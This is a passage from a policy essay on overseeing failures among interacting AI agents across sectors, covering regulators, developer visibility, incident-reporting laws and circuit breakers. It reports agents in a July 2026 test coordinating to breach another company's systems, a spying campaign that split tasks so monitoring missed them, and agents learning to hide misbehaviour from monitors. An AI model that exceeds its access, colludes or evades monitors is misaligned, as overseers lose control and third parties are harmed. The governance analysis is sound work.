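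This structure would suit failures between AI agents quite well, since national regulators would supply the detail and the Board would combine it. But Eurasia Group justified the Board mainly by the risk that rogue groups would turn AI into a weapon, and the three firms in the invented case were not rogues. The Board's powers are also unclear. The FSB can only coordinate, but GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late*, a summary of the plan, compares the Board's work to the way financial authorities handle monetary policy. A central bank can raise interest rates whether or not the banks agree, so a board with that sort of power over AI would be a far bigger step than another FSB.

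It is unclear whether rival governments would join. Bremmer argued in GZERO Media's *The AI power paradox* that China, the United States and Europe work together in the financial bodies, despite their conflicts, because global finance is too important to break. But his essay with Suleyman describes Washington and Beijing as treating AI development as a contest that only one side can win, which is a reason to doubt that they would cooperate on AI. Cooperation on failures between deployed agents might be easier than cooperation on limits to AI development, because neither country benefits when its own payment systems and power markets become unstable. Even so, a list of the models that a country's power grid and hospitals depend on would show an attacker what to target, so governments would probably share methods and warnings long before they shared that list.

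A month before the essay, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) made a more modest proposal in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They wanted countries to agree on a body that would observe AI, which they saw as a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. The group included Lewis Hammond, who later led the survey of multi-agent risks. In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, the same group noted how little anyone knew about what was happening in a field founded on data. An observatory could not order anyone to do anything, but it fits the present state of knowledge rather well, because somebody has to find out what the shared dependencies are before a body can limit the harm from them.

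### What Britain has announced

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement did not name any other members, or give the committee analysts or a right to companies' data.

A committee of ministers can still settle disputes between departments, pay for a study of shared dependencies or agree to put a bill before Parliament. It also has work to coordinate. *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions* (Wilson, 2026) criticised the government that summer for spreading AI across four departments. The science department was the planned home of the central risk function, so its break-up makes that team's fate even harder to trace. The new committee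 could revive the team's work. But ministers who meet from time to time can't watch for failures themselves, so they would depend on someone else to warn them.

Burnham also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. He explained his four proposed principles to a committee of senior MPs, in a session transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. And AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

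These principles mostly concern the companies that build advanced models and the danger that people will lose control of those models. Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI's capabilities could grow faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Compact as he described it would cover a model that deceived its developer or a laboratory that concealed an accident, but it would not obviously cover the night of the late wind. No developer had an incident to report that night, and an expert inside the laboratory would have found nothing wrong with the model.

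The principle about stepping in might cover groups of agents, since Burnham spoke of control "at every level". The duty to report incidents would help more if negotiators extended it to companies that use agents and to harm that no single company caused. A cross-sector body would need those reports most. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so governments still have time to ask for the wider duty.

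Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports will show officials when one attacker hits several industries, but they won't help where there is no attacker. Ministers have not ruled out going further. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote in a September letter to Parliament's business committee that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond.

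### Would a general body know enough?

Sector regulators would say that a general body would not understand what it was looking at. The European Union's AI Act, which applies to every industry, gives them some support. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* criticises the Act for prescribing detailed processes that may suit one use and not another. A requirement that works for credit scoring in a bank might be wrong for moderating content on a website. The Act itself assigns supervision in finance to the financial regulators.

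This is a strong argument against letting a general body write detailed rules, but a weaker one against letting it watch for failures. The energy regulator can better judge whether a burst of electricity buying is normal. The general body would ask who else has agents that react to the price, which experience in the energy industry doesn't answer. Finance divides the work in a similar way. Toronto Centre's *Integrating Microprudential Supervision with Macroprudential Policy*, a guide for supervisors, explains why the authority that supervises individual firms has to be deeply involved in overseeing the whole system. A cross-sector body could, and should, borrow staff from each regulator for a year or two.

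Borrowed staff would not give the body control over the remedies. Crockett pointed out that some of the tools for preventing a financial crisis belong to authorities with other priorities, such as tax officials and accounting bodies. If these authorities disagree about the problem or about whose job it is, weaknesses stay in place. During banking crises, supervisors, central banks and finance ministries usually agreed, but under pressure from events. A cross-sector AI body would need agreement from more authorities with less in common, ideally before anything had gone wrong. At the least, it would need a legal right to information and a rule that regulators must answer its warnings in public.

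Knowledge of AI may be scarcer than knowledge of any industry. If the regulators for energy, transport, health and water each tried to hire people who understood how agents interact, they would compete for the same few candidates. One shared team would make better use of them. Software could also do some of the watching. A review for the FCA recommended that the regulator develop AI agents to supervise firms and detect patterns that no single firm can see, and a cross-sector body could do the same on a larger scale. But if its agents ran on the same few models as the agents they were watching, they might well have the same blind spots.

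Reed and his co-authors doubt that regulators can get enough expertise at all. They think it may exist only among the staff of the major AI providers, and suggest that the law might require those companies to do the analysis themselves.

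## The case for the companies that run shared models and platforms

AI companies employ many of the people who understand agents, and they hold records of what agents do. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a water company each build an agent on the same model, and an update makes the model misread dates in a certain format. The bank's regulator hears about late payments, the health regulator about missed appointments, and the water regulator about pumps that ran on the wrong days. Each regulator would probably blame a local software fault. The model's developer could find the same mistake in all three customers' records and withdraw the update within hours.

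Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that one agent may provide both financial and legal services, which different agencies usually regulate. Each agency would see only its own part of the agent's work, while the company running the agent could see both. The company can also act faster, because it can suspend an account or restrict a feature within minutes, whereas a cross-sector body would have to persuade a regulator to issue an order.

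### What each layer can see

Chan and colleagues use the word "deployer" for a company that runs a model or an agent and offers it to users. The deployer, which is often also the developer, has access to all the agent's inputs and outputs, including the user's instructions, the replies from other software and the actions the agent requests. If one company had run all three agents in the invented case, its records would have contained the trading agent's loss limit, the supplier's tariff and the ceiling on what the lorries could pay. Someone would still have had to notice that a trading firm's loss limit mattered to a fleet of lorries. If the three firms had used models from three developers, each developer would have had only one of the three facts.

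A cloud provider rents out the computers on which agents run. It knows how much computing each customer uses and when, but it doesn't normally read their work. Chan and colleagues think cloud providers could help to oversee large deployments of agents that no deployer runs, because so many agents would use a noticeable amount of computing. A sudden surge might show that thousands of agents had become busy, though not what they were doing. A cloud provider that also sells access to models is a deployer too, so it can see more.

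The operator of an agent platform, such as a marketplace where agents from different makers trade, can see which agents deal with one another even when they run on different models. It cannot see what happens outside the platform. In the invented case, the operator of a platform that hosted the electricity trading would not have seen the lorries.

Companies that provide tools for agents, such as the weather service, see only the requests they receive. But the weather service was the only company with all three firms as customers. It could have listed everyone who relied on its forecast, a list the regulators lacked, though it knew nothing about its customers' bets on the wind.

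A payment network records who paid whom, how much and when. Mastercard, which now lets some cardholders authorise agents to buy things, could in principle notice ten thousand agents buying from one shop in the same hour, but it would not know why. It would have seen nothing useful on the night of the late wind, because businesses usually pay for electricity weeks after they use it.

The publisher of a messaging protocol sees the least, because two agents can follow the protocol's rules for exchanging messages without any company in between. The publisher can still influence what others see by requiring each message to carry information about the agent that sent it.

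All these companies have trouble monitoring agents that other people build and run. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and run an agent privately, or combine models from several deployers so that no deployer sees everything the agent does. In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. Downloadable models have become much more common since. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety law, told Mission Local in September 2026 that anyone could freely download "countless" models. A trading firm that wants to keep its strategy secret has a good reason to run its agents privately, and those agents are among the ones a watcher would most want to see.

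### Identifiers, activity records and incident data

Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to improve visibility into AI agents: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They presented these as options and did not call for governments to impose them immediately.

An identifier is a label attached to what an agent produces, such as a purchase or a request to another company's software. It might show only that an agent was involved, or it might point to a particular agent. It could also link to an "agent card" that records the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people responsible for it. If several people complained about a financial scam, for example, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. In the invented case, these cards would have helped only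 if they had listed the source of each agent's forecasts and someone had compared the cards.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behaviour as it happens. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because software has to decide at once whether to raise an alarm. Chan and colleagues also describe monitoring agents as a group. One agent moving money quickly may be harmless, but a great many doing so could crash a market, so the monitor would use identifiers to track agents together and raise an alarm when their combined activity passed a threshold. It might then pause an action until the user confirmed it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

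After a failure, investigators can use a deployer's log to learn why an agent acted, while a tool provider's log is better for seeing the effect on the tool. They could combine logs from several agents to model how a malfunction would spread from one to the next. Some harm takes months to appear, so companies might have to keep logs long after the agent is gone.

Other researchers took up these ideas. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support standards for identifiers and to study agents' logs with developers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observed that agents are in some ways easier to follow than human employees because they can record their own work automatically, but found that visibility remained limited. Industry adopted part of the scheme in Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025, in which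 agents describe themselves to one another in a file also called an agent card. This file mainly advertises what an agent can do and how to reach it, so it is more like a business card than the record Chan and colleagues had in mind.

Monitoring of groups of agents has made less progress. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson knew of no current monitoring method that did more than follow agents one at a time. This has already let attackers through. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had its model Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave each to a separate agent. The company's monitoring failed because the harm was visible only when the tasks were viewed together. All the agents ran on one developer's model, so the case counts against the view that holding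 the records is enough.

### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act makes the developers of the most advanced models responsible for systemic risk, but it defines that risk in terms of the models themselves. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 3(65) covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risks must also have a significant impact, either through the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A chain of failures among simple programs, like the two that priced a textbook at $24 million, would fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

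CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting wrote the relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, for an expected 5 to 15 companies. It covers companies that provide models, but not the systems that other firms build with them.

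The code covers interaction between models, but only as a possible cause of other risks. Under it, developers should consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems, or fails to coordinate or comes into conflict with them. But the code names only four systemic risks that every developer must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore study what happens when thousands of agents crowd into one market, or could just as easily decide that such herding needs no advanced capability and is outside the code.

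The duty to report incidents could reveal more failures between systems, because it applies once harm has happened. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places a similar duty on developers of the largest models, but its requirements differ.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | A model's direct or indirect part in serious harm, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it; catastrophic harm; or deception of the developer that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
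| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| First report | The harm, the chain of events, the model's part and the planned response | The date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

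The European version suits failures between systems much better. It covers indirect involvement, and the developer reports the chain of events and must later add a root-cause analysis and any related patterns in its monitoring data. California counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things in that incident, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The law excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed. When several agents have each done something ordinary, their developers could argue at length about which agents contributed materially.

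Neither set of rules would have done much about the late wind. The Californian threshold is far too high. The European code might have required a developer to report if patients had been seriously harmed by going without their medicines. But the deadline runs from the day the developer learns its model was involved, and nobody at the pharmacies would have known which model to ask about.

New York uses California's definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other agencies. California's office can do the same, and from January 2027 it must also produce an anonymised annual summary. The reporting section on Counsel Stack lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies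 as possible recipients of individual reports. It does not mention other developers, so a company could go on selling a model with a weakness that a rival had reported months earlier.

### The test in July 2026

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated with one another and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It also reported that earlier warning signs had not stopped the tests.

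OpenAI had the records, but the breach was first disclosed on 16 July by its victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected, and found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. This counts against the idea that the company with the best view will notice a failure first. However, Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these tests, so the episode is weak evidence about how well it watches its customers' agents. An alert from one of OpenAI's own tools also led it to the cause, which an outsider might never have found.

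OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July, apparently without any legal duty to publish it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The laws of California, New York and Illinois list four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth requires deception that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish without the details that a report is supposed to provide. In August an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. The European code looks stricter because it gives a developer five days to report its model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach.

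Arnold and Llerena want the duty to depend on how much an event would teach the government about the risks, even if it harmed nobody. They also want officials to be able to ask follow-up questions and warn other companies that have the same weakness. OpenAI now wants a stronger law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Anderson draws lessons about evaluation and monitoring from this incident and two others. One is that developers need to test groups of agents, since a group can have dangerous abilities that no member has. Most of the tests developers publish examine a single agent, which might reveal that the agent is willing to misbehave but not how the behaviour would spread. Anthropic has started to do more, and published experiments on groups of agents in August 2026.

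A monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, because copies of one model can go wrong together. Ideally it should come from a different model family, which is still unusual. Adding an AI monitor is still not a full solution, because the agents may learn to hide bad behaviour from it if training rewards that behaviour.

Anderson does not say who should do this work, but the lessons are a reason not to leave it to each developer alone. A developer can test a thousand copies of its own agent, but on an open market those copies would meet agents from other companies. A tester with access to several developers' models could reproduce that mixture far better. It could also more easily choose a monitor from another model family, which a developer would have to get from a competitor. But Anderson thinks that independent evaluators, like the developers, still underestimate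 failures that affect many agents at once.

### Self-interest, privacy and competition

A developer that finds a dangerous pattern may have to tell banks, hospitals and power companies all at once to stop using its product, so it has an obvious reason to wait for more evidence. Fines do little to change this. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer under the law.

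The usual reply is that companies should do the watching and governments should check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's law into practice, describes this as the law's basic design. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

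OpenAI decided how much outsiders could verify in the review of the July incident. It invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour. Mission Local reported that the reviewers could examine only an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity weeks before that period. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. They could therefore explain much about the agents but very little about why people at OpenAI had let the tests continue, which is what a regulator would most need to know. An independent investigation board would not have to accept such terms, and Britain's finance regulators can already appoint an expert to investigate a critical third party.

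Privacy is a more serious obstacle. As Chan and colleagues point out, if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, a record of the agent is close to a record of its user. Business customers also worry about their secrets, and some pay for services that keep no logs or delete them within days. A deployer can still check for abuse as it happens without storing anything, but then nobody can reconstruct a failure that the checks weren't set up to catch.

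Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how detailed the records are and how many of them anyone may see. An authority might routinely receive totals, but need a strong reason and an independent adjudicator's approval to see anything about a named user. The US regulator of futures trading already collects identifying details only from traders above a certain size. For failures between systems, totals would often be enough. For example, counting the agents in each industry that had requested the same forecast would expose the shared dependency without revealing what anyone did with the forecast. Privacy concerns therefore justify restricting access to full logs rather than collecting nothing.

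Competition law creates a different difficulty, because a developer needs its rivals' data to see all the interactions between AI systems. On 4 September 2026, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from exchanging information that would help them coordinate prices. The logs of pricing agents contain a lot of this information, so pooling them to detect collusion could make collusion easier. The European code encourages developers to share information about systemic risk, but only in ways that comply with EU law, so their lawyers have to work out how much they can share.

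The companies could avoid most of this by sending their totals to a public authority that combined them and returned only warnings. Legislators would have to state explicitly that such reports were lawful and bar the authority from passing one company's figures to another. A developer that serves two competing shops would still know the instructions given to both shops' pricing agents, and it may also sell an agent that competes with them. Asking developers to study their customers' agents more closely would increase that advantage unless the law stopped them from using what they learned for any other purpose.

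## The case for limiting damage instead of relying on detection

All three kinds of watcher have to notice trouble, understand it and get someone to act. On the night of the late wind, they would have had about four hours to do this, starting at two in the morning, while the agents could change a price or an order in seconds. People who think no watcher will be fast or well informed enough want engineers and regulators to decide in advance how far a failure can spread. A ship's watertight compartments limit flooding in the same way, even if the crew never finds the hole.

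Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents at once, so governments should outlaw large swarms of them. Such a ban would not have applied to the invented case, in which three firms ran one agent each. A limit meant to contain failures between systems has to apply to the connections between agents, whoever owns them.

### Accidents that nobody can foresee

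The sociologist Charles Perrow made the general argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, shipping and other risky industries. Perrow thought that two properties together make serious accidents close to inevitable. One is complexity, which AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government patient safety site, explains as meaning that operators cannot immediately foresee what an action will lead to. The other is tight coupling, in which one step leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. In a system with both properties, several faults can combine to cause what Perrow called a system accident, which no designer planned for and no operator understands until the critical moment has passed.

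Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A presidential commission mainly blamed the operators, but Perrow blamed the plant's interconnections, which let malfunctions combine quickly and in unexpected ways. According to Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, Perrow later suggested that the theory might also apply to financial markets. It fits agents that trade with one another fairly well, except that Perrow's accidents begin with parts that break, and nothing broke on the night of the late wind.

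Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because one operator who departs from the plan can upset everything, while complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, because the plan won't cover what is happening. He saw no way to have both without changing the system itself. Roughly speaking, a cross-sector body is better suited to central control and a group of sector regulators to improvising, so if Perrow was right, neither can be fully adequate while the agents remain tightly coupled.

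Perrow's theory is also awkward for supporters of built-in limits, because he distrusted safety devices. A device may fail or be too weak, and its designers can only prepare for events they have imagined. The 1985 review of the book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* pointed to the gas leak at Bhopal, India, a few months after the book came out. Equipment meant to neutralise the gas did not operate because the pressure exceeded its design limits, and a protective curtain of water reached about 100 feet, some 30 feet below the gas. Precautions also add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book. In shipping, Perrow found that owners had used safety technology to push for more output.

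The most promising limits therefore loosen the coupling, by adding time or removing connections, and don't depend on another device working when a failure happens. Collins thinks better incentives and competent management could still make many of these systems safer, which is a reason to keep supervising them.

### Circuit breakers

Every circuit breaker needs something to measure, a threshold, an action and a way to start again. US stock exchanges use "limit up-limit down", which they adopted after a sudden crash in May 2010. Software calculates each share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, normally 5% either side for large companies. Nobody may trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes and then restarts with an auction, which collects orders to find a price at which they can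 trade. All of this works without anyone identifying why the price moved, which is the main attraction for people who doubt that a watcher would identify the cause.

Pausing share trading is fairly safe, since few people are harmed if they can't sell a share for five minutes, but stopping a hospital's electricity supply isn't. In the invented case, the trading agent's loss limit and the lorries' price ceiling were in effect circuit breakers, and each protected the firm that set it while shifting the problem to others. A limit designed to protect deliveries would have let every lorry charge enough for its morning round, whatever the price of electricity.

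Breeden raised the idea of limits for AI in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June. She said the question was now whether the system could "observe and contain" the behaviour that resulted from firms' use of models, not only whether firms could use them well. One option was a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as something for research to explore, and noted that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work. But she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does.

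A circuit breaker that stops all trading can be triggered by price alone. A kill switch for faulty AI still depends on detection, because someone has to know which orders come from AI and which model is at fault.

Breeden, thinking mainly of cyberattacks, also asked how firms could keep operating after a failure. One bank might take over another's basic services, as Ukraine arranged in its 2022 "Power Banking" programme. Important firms might keep completely separate back-up systems, or be able to rebuild their main ones quickly on machines with no software installed. These measures help whether the cause is an attack, a bad update or something nobody has identified yet. In the invented case, a few days' stock of medicine at each pharmacy would have helped in the same way.

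### Separation and diversity

Nagaraj and Lee give the most precise account of what separation and diversity can achieve. They treat a failure rather like an infection, which has some chance of passing along each link between agents. Multiplying that chance by the number of links each agent has gives a branching ratio. If the ratio is below one, the failure dies out, and if it is above one, it can reach a large part of the population.

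For example, suppose each agent has links to four others on average and a failure passes along half of them. The ratio is 2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four groups with no links between them limits the outbreak to 20% of them, and splitting them into sixteen groups limits it to 5%. Running different models lowers the chance of transmission. If a trick that works on one agent works on its neighbour only a fifth of the time, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Separation helps less against an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group at once, because the groups' losses then add up to the original 80%.

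Neither measure helps if one event hits every agent directly. Nagaraj and Lee show this using the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes. In their illustration, each agent does 0.15 units of harm on average in ordinary conditions, and a fault in the shared model, which occurs 3% of the time, adds 1 unit for every agent. In a very large group, cases with the fault make up three-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes. Average harm in those outcomes is 0.15 plus 0.6, or 0.75 units per agent, compared with 0.18 across all outcomes. If the agents' troubles were independent, they would average out as the group grew, and even the worst outcomes would approach 0.15, but adding agents does not reduce the harm per agent from a shared fault.

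The 0.75 falls only if someone prevents the fault or exposes fewer agents to it. Using different models can reduce exposure when the agents share a model, but the three agents in the invented case could have run on different models and still read the same wind forecast.

Nagaraj and Lee reach their strongest conclusion about actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. In their model, no monitoring or intervention while the agents are running changes the probability of eventual disaster. This applies to circuit breakers as much as to watchers. The remaining options are to prevent agents from taking such actions or to expose fewer agents to the shared fault. Halving either the danger or the exposure halves the extra risk. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that controls come too late to stop an irreversible action. A bank that holds large payments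 for an hour makes them reversible for that hour, which gives a watcher time to stop them.

In the model, diversity among agents offers less protection once they respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee imagine agents that share no model, data or tools but copy their peers a little in calm conditions and much more under stress. Harm in the worst 5% of outcomes is then about 0.29 units, compared with an average of 0.17. Splitting the agents into 16 groups removes about four-fifths of that gap if each group faces its own conditions, which it wouldn't in a market-wide panic. Nobody has tested whether real agents copy one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture.

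A compromised agent can also persuade another to act by making its request look authorised. In a group whose technical links give a safe ratio of 0.8, letting each agent message four others raises the ratio to 1.2 if one request in ten succeeds, and an outbreak can then reach 31% of the group. This assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure through both technical links and messages. If it can only pass on the message, the outbreak still dies out. A company could therefore divide its network carefully but still leave a way for failures to spread by letting all its agents message one another.

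All these numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee did not estimate them from real deployments. Their agents are also linked at random, while real networks have hubs, such as the weather service, from which a failure could spread much further than one would expect from the average. The model is a good guide to which measures work on which kind of failure, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether any real market is above or below the threshold.

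### Rules for the place where agents meet

Rules about which agents may message one another change the agents' surroundings rather than the agents themselves. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that people should invest as seriously in such rules as in making individual agents behave well. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that are warned about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and return with a full catch. Fewer boats will turn back next time. A well-behaved agent could face the same disadvantage against less scrupulous agents in a setting where no one enforces rules or imposes penalties.

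Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for groups of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent with human values. Bad actors can cause this behaviour, but it can also arise without them, as it did on the night of the late wind. An electricity market could have prevented the trouble that night by requiring agents that control large loads to spread their demand over several hours, which would have made the lorries charge in turns.

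*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people escape constant conflict only by submitting to a sovereign. Baronchelli instead expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets. His version is more realistic than a single sovereign, but it leaves open who would have made the rule about the lorries, which belonged to no platform.

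Rules that only help agents coordinate may also come too late. The MIT Media Lab simulated greedy agents fishing the same waters under two different coordination protocols. In both groups the agents cut the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200 within a few rounds, because they felt the effects of overfishing only after a delay. The results then diverged, and under one protocol the stock never stabilised. A fixed catch limit could have prevented the early collapse, but whoever set it would have needed to know roughly how many fish there were.

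### The trading pauses of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US circuit breakers went off more than a thousand times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of securities and have shares that trade on an exchange. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, but they need reliable prices for both to do this.

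Asian markets had fallen heavily, and US shares opened sharply lower. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, later found that safeguards against a crash had kept nearly half of the securities the funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders therefore had trouble valuing the funds, and the funds' prices plunged and set off the halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports the SEC's count of 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 were in other securities. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracked Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, and those shares had all opened on time.

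The pauses then made it harder for prices to recover. Some pauses came within a minute of trading starting or resuming, according to the ICI, a fund industry group. The price bands were twice as wide as usual just after the opening, so a fund could fall in larger steps than it could later rise. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, also allowed only a narrow range of prices when it reopened a fund after a halt. SEC staff believed this range slowed the rebound and may have caused further delays, Financial Advisor reported.

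Eric Noll, head of the broker Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had often skipped the reopening auctions, which kept the cycle going (SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*). Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, acknowledged in remarks reported by Markets Media, and anyone who sold at those prices took a real loss.

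This is evidence against limits that treat each part of a system separately. The rule was microprudential in that it paused one security at a time, although a fund's price depends on the prices of everything in it. A separate breaker that stops the whole share market did not trigger, because the main index never fell the required 7%. The exchanges also lacked a uniform approach to stress, as the law firm Katten noted in its summary of the SEC's findings. The episode is weaker evidence against circuit breakers in general, since a five-second pause in futures trading had helped to end the crash of May 2010.

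The exchanges changed their rules afterwards. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes wider price ranges for reopening auctions, automatic extensions of halts, and a requirement that new price bands arrive before trading resumes. NYSE also stopped accepting stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once it falls to a set price and so add to the selling.

The shared rule on pauses also needed repeated corrections. An SEC staff memo discusses the rule's twelfth amendment, in which the exchanges proposed dropping one of the grounds for declaring a pause. SEC economists also found that pauses were much more common in the class of securities that includes most smaller companies than in the rule's other class, so the rule was stricter in practice for some shares than for others.

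### Setting the limits and finding where the strain goes

The main objection to relying on limits is that someone still has to set them, and the repairs to the trading rules support it. A threshold that is too low triggers too many pauses, and one that is too high does nothing. The right level also changes whenever firms replace the models their agents run on. Supporters can fairly reply that whoever sets the limits doesn't have to work quickly. The SEC's staff took four months to publish their 88-page study of one morning, and the study was still useful. A regulator that couldn't have caught the late wind at three in the morning could still review a threshold once a year.

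The body watching for these failures would also need the power to impose limits on damage. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis of cyberattacks, firms left to themselves spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to other firms. The shortfall is greatest among the firms whose failure would spread furthest. Similarly, a company that picks the best model for its money has little reason to add diversity by avoiding the model its competitors use. Perrow's example of shipowners suggests that the body should also check whether companies respond to a new circuit breaker by giving their agents more money and less supervision.

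A limit can also shift strain elsewhere, which a yearly review within one industry would not reveal. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical case in which a cloud provider goes down and its customers' agents rush to rent servers from other providers. Those providers' agents treat this as a possible cyberattack, locking out new customers and slowing down existing ones. Companies with their own servers switch to them, and electricity demand jumps. Power utilities' agents respond with rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving vehicles that depend on the cloud pull over, and ambulances get stuck behind them.

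Locking out a suspected attack and cutting demand on an overloaded grid are both sensible limits, and a specialist in either industry might well approve them. To find the flaw beforehand, someone would have to ask cloud providers where their customers would go when a limit took effect, then ask utilities whether they could supply enough power there. A stress test covering both industries could do this without anyone watching the agents in real time. After August 2015, the exchanges could rewrite the rules for their own auctions, and the SEC oversaw both the exchanges and the funds. In most countries, no single regulator has such authority over both cloud providers and the power grid.

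## Do AI agents fail together, and across sectors?

Suppose 20 organisations each run an AI agent that gets 5% of its decisions wrong. If the errors are independent, at least half of the agents will be wrong at the same time about once in 90 million decisions. Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all 20 at once, such as a bad forecast. Each agent is still wrong 5% of the time, but all 20 now fail together about once in 40 decisions.

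A regulator that tests one agent will measure a 5% error rate whether the agents err independently or share a common cause of error, however long it tests. It could test all 20 agents, each on different cases, and still measure 5% for each. To detect the common cause, someone has to give at least two agents the same cases and compare their errors. A thousand shared cases would be enough, since two independent agents would both err in two or three of them, while two agents with the common cause would both err in about 26.

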